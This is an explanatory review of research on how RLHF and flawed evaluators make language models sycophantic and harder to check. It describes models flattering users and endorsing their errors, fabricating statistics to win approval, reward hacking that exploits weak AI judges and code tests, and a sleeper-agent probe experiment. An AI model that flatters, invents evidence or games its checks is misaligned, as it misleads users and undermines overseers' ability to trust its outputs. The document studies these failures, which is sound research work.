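People who choose by shortcut may be only vaguely aware of what they chose and why. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions*, using a method from psychology. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one, as RLHF raters do. For some pairs, they then had to justify their choice with the selected reply in front of them. Four times per person, the page showed the other reply instead and presented it as their choice.

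Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none of their four. One participant chose a reply that used the planet Venus to explain Lucifer's title "morning star". The page then swapped in a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The result suggests that a written justification is poor evidence of how a rater made the choice, and that many preferences between chatbot replies are weak. Weak preferences become a problem for training when a shared cue, such as a confident tone, pushes many of them in the same direction. The result does not mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, since rating platforms do not swap people's answers. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps without saying so, since 40% showed some awareness of them in their justifications or in a questionnaire afterwards.

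Wu also tested fifteen AI judges by falsely telling them that they had preferred the other reply. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier answer was still in the conversation. But when Wu reported a judge's choice correctly and urged it to reconsider, the typical judge changed its choice in about 91% of cases.

### Approval for agreement

People also give higher ratings to AI systems that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what a user has done. They included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

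The technology news site The Decoder quotes an example from the study, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received endorsement rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right" than those who received criticism, and they were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the conversations about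 real conflicts.

They also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. If developers trained a model on ratings like these, they would reward agreement. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI and not a person lowered their opinion of the reply but did not weaken its influence.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like endorsement because it lets them keep a good opinion of themselves without changing anything. Participants also seem to have taken agreement as a sign of good judgement, since they often described the endorsing chatbots as objective or fair.

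The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from criticism. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, and some participants who felt more in the right may have been right.

### Would an ideal reasoner be misled too?

The endorsing replies in these experiments were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This kind of omission underlies one objection to blaming people's shortcuts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that a chatbot selecting evidence to suit a user's opinion will mislead even a perfect reasoner who does not know about the selection.

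In their model, a user gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h), picks one hypothesis in proportion to these probabilities, and tells the chatbot. Call the chosen hypothesis h\*. An impartial chatbot would reply with evidence drawn from the world, and Bayes' rule would gradually lead the user to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its evidence d from p(d | h\*), which means that it offers the kind of evidence one would expect if the user were right. The user takes this for independent evidence and updates as usual:

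p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / sum over all h′ of p(d | h′) × p(h′)

Suppose a user thinks hypotheses A and B are equally likely. A predicts a red card 80% of the time, and B predicts one 20% of the time. If the user names A, the chatbot shows a red card with 80% probability, which raises the user's belief in A to 80%. Otherwise it shows a blue card, which lowers that belief to 20%. The user's belief in A therefore averages 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. A user who names B moves equally far towards B. Average belief in A across all users stays at 50%, so as a group they are no closer to the truth, but most are now more confident in the hypothesis they named.

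Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, the average belief after the conversation is the same as before it. Averaged over the hypotheses users might name, the probability of seeing evidence d equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. But if the chatbot keeps supplying evidence for one hypothesis, an individual user becomes more and more confident in it.

The researchers tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle from psychology. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

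| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. None of its output was false, because its examples fitted the true rule.

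The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance, and the large gap between random examples and the default chatbot comes from an unplanned comparison. More people also dropped out of the random condition than any other. The puzzle took about five minutes and participants had nothing at stake, so people may respond differently when they discuss beliefs they care about.

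Knowing about the selection helps only up to a point. A user who knew that every example came from their own guess would ignore the examples. Real users are more likely to suspect a bias without knowing how strong it is. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated ideal reasoners in this position in 100-round conversations. The chatbot sometimes replied impartially and sometimes picked the fact that best supported what the user had just said.

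Even when the chatbot could state only true facts, sycophancy made users more likely to reach 99% confidence in a false belief. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic did so much less often, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts misled these informed users more than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing facts.

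"Heuristic" therefore describes only part of the failure. Someone who trusts a confident tone could do better by examining the same answer more carefully, but someone whose chatbot has filtered the evidence may reason perfectly and still go wrong, because they do not know how the chatbot selected it. Lang and colleagues' ideal evaluator had the same difficulty, since it did not know the generator's policy. Batista and Griffiths' experiment is consistent with their model, but it cannot show how much of the error came from the selected evidence alone, because the participants were ordinary people who may also have taken shortcuts.

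It also leaves open why the default chatbot chose confirming examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that RLHF may have trained it to agree with users because agreement earns higher ratings, but they also mention causes that involve no mistake by an evaluator. The chatbot may have treated the user's guess as a request for supporting examples, or it may have continued the conversation in the way most consistent with what the user had already said.

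## How reward learning amplifies a bias in the ratings

If ratings made Batista and Griffiths' chatbot agreeable, the reward model must have learned from the raters' choices to score agreement higher, and optimising for that score must then have made the chatbot agree more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when each of these happens.

They study prompts that convey a false belief. In one, the user says they think muscle can turn into fat without exercise, but aren't sure, and asks whether it can. A reply either agrees with the belief or corrects it. A model's sycophancy is the share of its replies to such prompts that agree.

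### From choices to a reward gap

If a rater compares two agreeing replies, the choice tells the reward model nothing about whether agreement is better than correction. Only mixed pairs do that, meaning pairs with one agreeing reply and one correction. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as

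B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P)).

The logarithm reverses the formula that turns reward scores into predicted choices. Each term is therefore the lead in score that the agreeing reply would need to win that often. The mean reward gap is the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of corrections.

Their Theorem 4 states that the gap is positive exactly when B is positive, and the proof shows that the gap equals B. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any score to any reply, and raters whose choices fit the formula. Under those conditions, reward learning neither adds nor removes bias.

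A reward model can score agreement lower on average even when raters prefer it most of the time. Suppose that 90% of agreeing replies are tactful and win 60% of their mixed pairs, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but its average score is lower (B is about −0.09) because the fawning replies score low enough to outweigh the tactful replies' small advantage.

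Real choices won't fit the formula exactly. Theorem 5 allows for this, provided that the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between some δ and 1 − δ. If ε is the reward model's average error in predicting these choices, then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ)).

With B = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, for example, the gap must be positive if the average error is below 8 percentage points. With larger errors, it can be positive or negative. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible replies in which B is 0.316 but the gap is −0.066, so the raters' bias towards agreement becomes a slight bias against it.

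### From the gap to behaviour

The optimisation step maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model, the generator as it was before this training. Shapira and colleagues write β for the strength of optimisation: the higher β is, the weaker the penalty. The policy that solves this problem exactly gives each reply a probability proportional to

base model's probability × exp(β × reward).

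In an invented example, a base model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. When raters compare an agreeing reply with a correction, they prefer the agreeing one 62% of the time, whichever two replies they see. The log-odds of 62% are about 0.5, so every agreeing reply scores 0.5 more than every correction. At β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.3 × exp(0.5) = 0.49 against 0.70 for correction, so 41% of replies agree. At β = 4, its weight is 0.3 × exp(2) = 2.22, and 76% agree. The table adds other values of β and a second base model, which initially agrees only 2% of the time.

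| Strength of optimisation (β) | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 41% | 3% |
| 2 | 54% | 5% |
| 4 | 76% | 13% |
| 8 | 96% | 53% |

The raters' preference is 62% in every row, so a mild preference can produce a model that almost always agrees, even if the raters don't become more biased.

Theorem 1 gives the size of the change for any β:

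change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / Z.

A is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 for a correction, and Z is the average of the weight, exp(β × reward). Both the covariance and the average are taken over the base model's replies. The covariance is positive if agreeing replies tend to have higher weights, and its sign determines whether training makes agreement more or less common. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) = 0.136. Dividing by Z, which is 1.195, shows that the agreement rate rises 11 points, from 30% to 41%. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

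The factor 0.3 × 0.7 reflects how often the base model gives each kind of reply. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the base model is sure of its answer whatever the user believes. The second column of results supports this for weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation even the 2% model agrees more often than not. Only a base model that never agrees is completely safe, because reweighting cannot produce a reply that has zero probability. For sycophancy, the premise that training must be able to reach the misleading output is usually met, because the base model already produces that output.

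When optimisation is weak, the mean reward gap is enough to predict whether sycophancy rises or falls. By Theorem 2, if agreement and reward have a positive covariance, averaged over the prompts, sycophancy rises for every β up to some unspecified limit. Beyond that limit, a few extreme scores can determine the direction instead. Suppose, in the example, that 5% of corrections are excellent and score 2, while the rest still score 0. Agreeing replies still score 0.5, which is the higher average. Agreement rises to 35% at β = 1 but falls to 2% at β = 4, because the higher β gives much more weight to the excellent corrections. Similarly, rare agreeing replies with very high scores could raise agreement at high β even if corrections had the higher average.

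Theorem 3 covers best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. It requires no assumption about training, only that no two replies tie for the top score. Here the change in the agreement rate depends on the covariance between agreement and a reply's rank, so the size of the lead in score no longer matters. If every agreeing reply outscores every correction, however slightly, a base model that agrees 30% of the time will agree 76% of the time with N = 4, since all four replies are corrections only 24% of the time.

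### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for positive gaps in three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user either included a wrong guess or challenged the model's first answer with a question such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them all.

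The mean reward gap was positive for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with slightly higher rates for the challenges. The rates were similar across the three reward models, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. For most prompts, then, the reward models scored correction higher on average, and optimising against them should reduce sycophancy.

To test this, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different language model. As predicted, agreement rose with N for prompts with a positive gap and fell for those with a negative gap. Over the whole set of prompts, a version of this second model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original.

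The test confirms the link from reward to behaviour but not the link from raters to reward, because nobody measured how raters would have judged these pairs. Part of the gap may also reflect style, since the instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident replies, and the test did not control for length or tone. The reward models are also small, and those behind commercial chatbots may do better or worse.

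### How much do raters prefer agreement?

In an earlier study of raters' preferences, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of human comparisons collected by the AI developer Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose, but no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful replies. In the invented example, an effect of that size, a preference of 56% instead of 62%, would still raise agreement from 30% to 53% at β = 4.

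Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. To get a persuasive sycophantic reply to each misconception, they generated 4,096 and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

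Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. For example, the model repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem less often under best-of-N selection but more often during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of training must have contributed to it.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and depends heavily on the setting. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how much the replies in three sets of human comparisons validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved validation.

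| Source of the ratings | Preferred reply more validating | Equal | Preferred reply less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid raters playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment: raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more validating reply won about 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference concerned claims that were true. For false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more validating reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less validating one. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters favored the less validating reply by 2.3 points. *ELEPHANT* (2025) also found mixed results in 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred replies offered more emotional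 validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery. But they also describe how sycophancy could arise without such a preference. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will rightly reward agreement, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It would then overrate agreement with false beliefs even though no rater had done so. Theorem 4 excludes this possibility because it assumes that the reward model can score every reply to every prompt separately, whereas a real one has to generalise. When sycophancy arises this way, the failure lies in reward learning, and better judgement by the raters would not fix it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so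 how often this happens is unknown.

### People who rate answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with a false belief. The agreeing reply may feel kinder, even to someone who doesn't share the belief. Or the rater may share the belief and choose the reply they think is right. They conjecture that this second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is certain to hold whatever belief the prompt expresses. If so, independent raters should produce a less sycophantic reward model.

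Nobody has tested this conjecture. The high figure for false moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits it, since voters there judge answers to their own questions, but the three datasets also differ in prompts, instructions and raters. Independent raters would not help with misconceptions that most people share. The raters in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had not written the prompts but still sometimes preferred the sycophantic reply.

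On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on ratings of this kind. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

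The people who decided on the release also relied on approval. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that a change in rewards can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic within a single update. It is weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings in particular, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it presented its diagnosis as an early assessment. The old reward signal had restrained sycophancy, so how a developer weights its signals can matter as much as the bias in any one of them.

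### A shared bias that agreement checks miss

Developers often check a reward model by testing whether it predicts ratings held back from training. This test can show that the model predicts the ratings poorly, but not that the raters share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, examine one possible source of shared bias, the mental state of people who rate for hours under pressure or read distressing material. They hypothesise that strained raters come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation.

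Suppose that raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points. If they were otherwise indifferent, their overall preference for that reply would rise from 50% to 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the bias. A reward model fitted to these ratings would score the validating reply 0.12 higher, and optimisation at β = 4 would multiply its odds by about 1.6. Held-back ratings from the same people would contain the same bias, so testing the reward model against them would not reveal it.

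Shared working conditions can also make a large group of raters less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This makes the bias harder to estimate but does not increase it.

These figures are all illustrative. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from people comparing chatbot replies, and the two researchers have not yet carried out the audit they propose. However, their argument about checks applies to any bias that the raters share, including a preference for agreement or a confident tone, so it does not depend on strain.

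### Evaluators that are not human

Theorems 1 to 3 take the reward as given, so they hold whether the scores come from people, an AI judge or an ordinary program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training in which a program or an AI model checks each output, for example against an answer key. These checkers make many mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. On the same set, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, usually because of their format.

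AI judges sometimes accept replies that contain no answer. When researchers submitted only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of the replies on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, but larger judges were not reliably less likely to accept such replies. When researchers trained a generator using rewards from a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

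Evaluators that are ordinary programs can be exploited too. Tests for code often accept faulty programs. On 28.5% of a sample of software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The generator learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop.

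The damage in this second experiment depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the generator used it at the start. Shapira and colleagues' covariance depends on the same two things. Both results support the premise that errors must follow a pattern for training to exploit them. Random errors can still make training fail if there are enough of them, as when a Llama model's training collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed.

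Testing a judge before training may not reveal the problem, because the generator's outputs change during training. One AI judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Adding more judges gives limited help, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

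AI judges can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude Opus wrote that the judge should reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases after training with instructions that emphasised these values, and in 36.9% after training with instructions that favoured the opposite values. The effect is small, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions.

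Instructions against sycophancy don't necessarily prevent it either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of an AI judge, Gemma, which followed the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight. This suggests that replacing human ratings with rules or AI feedback can introduce other biases, some of them also toward sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such a replacement because it would avoid the raters' biases, but they also derive a penalty on agreement that can be applied to the reward whether people or an AI supplied the ratings.

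Human psychology therefore explains only part of the problem. It can explain what a particular group of raters tends to approve, such as flattering replies, which helps predict what a generator trained on their ratings will do. But it does not explain why a judge accepts a colon as the answer to a mathematics problem. Training still teaches the generator to exploit this error, because the error is predictable and the generator can produce the output that triggers it.

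Human and AI evaluators are also hard to separate in practice. AI judges learn from text that people wrote, and often from people's ratings, so they may have inherited their preference for agreement from people. The Claude 2 reward model that preferred sycophantic replies was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues' tests do not show which set of judgements caused that preference.

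## Experiments on whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch

A generator can learn to score well with a reward model without fooling its readers. To test whether it fools people too, Wen and colleagues trained two models with RLHF in a September 2024 study and hired evaluators to judge outputs from before and after the training. The models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even then.

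### Two tasks and three training rewards

One task was reading comprehension. The generator, built on Meta's Llama 2, had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and write an argument for its choice. The other task was to write a program for a difficult coding problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and problems had 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues first trained each generator to imitate example solutions. They then ran RLHF with three different rewards:

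- The task-specific reward came from a reward model that had learned from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about such passages. The people who made those judgements had no time limit.
- The general reward came from a reward model that had learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena.
- The programming reward came from an ordinary piece of software, which rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests.

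The programming reward stands in for a human evaluator. In a pilot, people checked programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The two-test rule matched people's verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between people's verdicts and true correctness. However, no human ratings were used to train the programming model.

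In the evaluation, 35 people judged the reading answers and 10 judged the programs. The readers were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programmers were students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's work, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than the average anonymous rater.

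Readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. A typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could only search it for support. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes and could run tests. They earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they had been. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

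### What changed after training

Evaluators estimated the probability that an output was correct, and any estimate above 50% counted as approval. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each comparison, so the two rates cover the same questions.

| Training reward | Approval (points) | Correctness (points) | Wrong verdicts | False acceptance |
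|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | Little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | Little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Tossing a coin would produce 50% wrong verdicts, so after training with the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than a coin.

With the general reward, nearly all of the rise in approval came from wrongly accepted answers. Adding the share of answers approved to the share judged wrongly, then subtracting the share that were correct, gives twice the share of wrongly accepted answers. In Wen and colleagues' figures, approval rose by 9.4 points, wrong verdicts rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8, so this total rose by 18.6 points. Wrongly accepted answers therefore rose by 9.3 points as a share of all answers.

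So the readers got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more lenient. Leniency would also have led them to accept more of the right answers, and they accepted hardly any more of those. Compared with the starting model, the trained model also meets Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, since it gained approval while evaluators overestimated it more.

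Wen and colleagues checked two other explanations for the result. People did not appear to try less hard with the trained model's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Nor did the result come from a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% of programmers. With only ten programmers, the programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the others).

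### How the wrong outputs became more convincing

The Llama 2 generator invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and readers noticed, but afterwards they looked like real evidence. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, the trained generator chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up economic statistics. The reader accepted the answer and wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

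Other arguments quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even a reader who looked them up. Before training, the generator might begin an argument by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to catch. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were usually consistent, and any faulty causal reasoning in them was harder to see.

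The programs changed in three ways:

- **They passed the evaluators' own tests.** Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five. One program passed four of the evaluator's tests and earned a verdict of "correct" with full confidence, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.
- **They became harder to read.** The trained model divided its wrong programs into fewer separate functions and used more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to depend on their tests.
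- **They contained fewer of the slips that programmers look for first**, such as reading past the end of a list.

The training reward explains the first change fairly simply. The generator was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and evaluators also relied on easy tests, so a program that passed the reward's tests would often pass the evaluators' tests too. The generator did not need to learn anything about people. Wen and colleagues had predicted that this shared weakness would let a trick that worked on the reward also work on the evaluators.

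### Training on correctness instead

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the generators on the true reward, which an answer earned only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, rose much less than it had with the other rewards.

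This comparison is the most important one for the argument about evaluators. The evaluators and the training method were the same, but the reward differed. The flaws in the reward therefore mattered, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model's mistakes more convincing regardless of what it rewards.

It leaves open which flaws are responsible. In the reading task, the reward models scored both the answer and the argument, while the true reward scored only the answer. Training on correctness therefore did not reward the generator for arguing well, and Wen and colleagues found that its explanations were generally unconvincing and led readers to choose "unsure". Because that choice counts as withholding approval, some of the lower false acceptance may reflect weak arguments rather than better judgement by the readers.

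The programming comparison is easier to interpret because the programs come without arguments for their correctness. Evaluators in that comparison became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. But the flawed reward was the two-test rule, so the comparison shows the harm of training on a poor imitation of an evaluator. To isolate the effect of human error, researchers would have to train one generator on hurried human verdicts and another on careful, well-informed ones, then have the same people judge the outputs of both.

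### A probe that found nothing

A tool that reads a model's internal activity might find errors that evaluators cannot see. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained in earlier work to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They had trained the probe only on the difference between "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the model was a helpful AI. It separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its good ones with a score of 99.3% on a measure where chance is 50%.

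Wen and colleagues built a stronger version with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. This version still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did no better than chance on the programs from their own RLHF model.

One possible reason is that the sleeper agent has two distinct behaviours, with a trigger that switches between them, which gives a probe a difference to detect. A generator that RLHF has made more convincing may write correct and incorrect programs in the same way. Its incorrect programs would then be deceptive by the functional definition but not by a definition that requires intent. However, the failure of one kind of probe on one small model is weak evidence that there was nothing to detect. It better supports Wen and colleagues' practical point that a method that catches deliberately planted deception may not catch the unplanned kind.

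### Missing text in the reading task

Wen and colleagues attributed their results to "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found two problems with the reading task.

The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The generator did not see most of the passage either, because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average passage has about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, it judged that they did not in roughly 86% to 88% of cases.

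When researchers repeated the training with the general reward, the generator gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The researchers had not known that the starting model, which Wen and colleagues had released, already answered B in 88.5% of cases. Even a careful reader cannot notice this pattern by judging one answer at a time, but tallying the answers reveals it.

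Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up. They gave the full passage to both the generator and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the generator reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts with the text missing again, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the difference in accuracy clearly came from the full passages. But the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. They attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this result shows that the change of model or prompts must have played some part. They did not have the computing budget to test the effects of the model and the prompts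 separately. The original pattern was also small, with accuracy falling by only about two points.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real evaluators do not have time to check long articles either. Wen added that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text of the story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to check arguments against, and that the paper never mentions the missing text.

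The critique did not repeat the tests on human readers and gives no reason to doubt that they accepted many more wrong answers, but it changes the likely cause. For most questions, the generator had no way to work out the right answer, so a more convincing argument was the main way to earn a higher reward. The argument about evaluators rests on the premise that misleading outputs are sometimes easier to reach than good ones, and this set-up nearly guaranteed that. When the generator could work out the right answers, it learned to give them, even though the reward still came from a model of general human preferences. In the original study, then, the failure lay mostly in the evidence that the designers gave the generator and the reward model. The readers' shortcuts explain why the resulting arguments persuaded them.

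The programming task has a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might encourage dense code, so it may be partly responsible, along with the reward, for the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues did not run a corrected version of this task. Of the two tasks, the programming task now provides the better evidence that a flawed reward makes errors harder to catch, but that evidence rests on ten evaluators and a simulated rater.

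### What other studies add

Nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a corrected set-up or a much larger model. A larger model could solve more of the problems honestly and so have less to gain from persuasion, but its remaining errors might be more convincing. Evaluators might also do better if they had more time, or if they marked individual steps instead of giving a single verdict. Wen and colleagues name both as open questions.

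A few related experiments point in the same direction as the original study. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, all four kinds also became more common. Approval and misleading language rose together, but the study did not measure whether people became worse at spotting errors.

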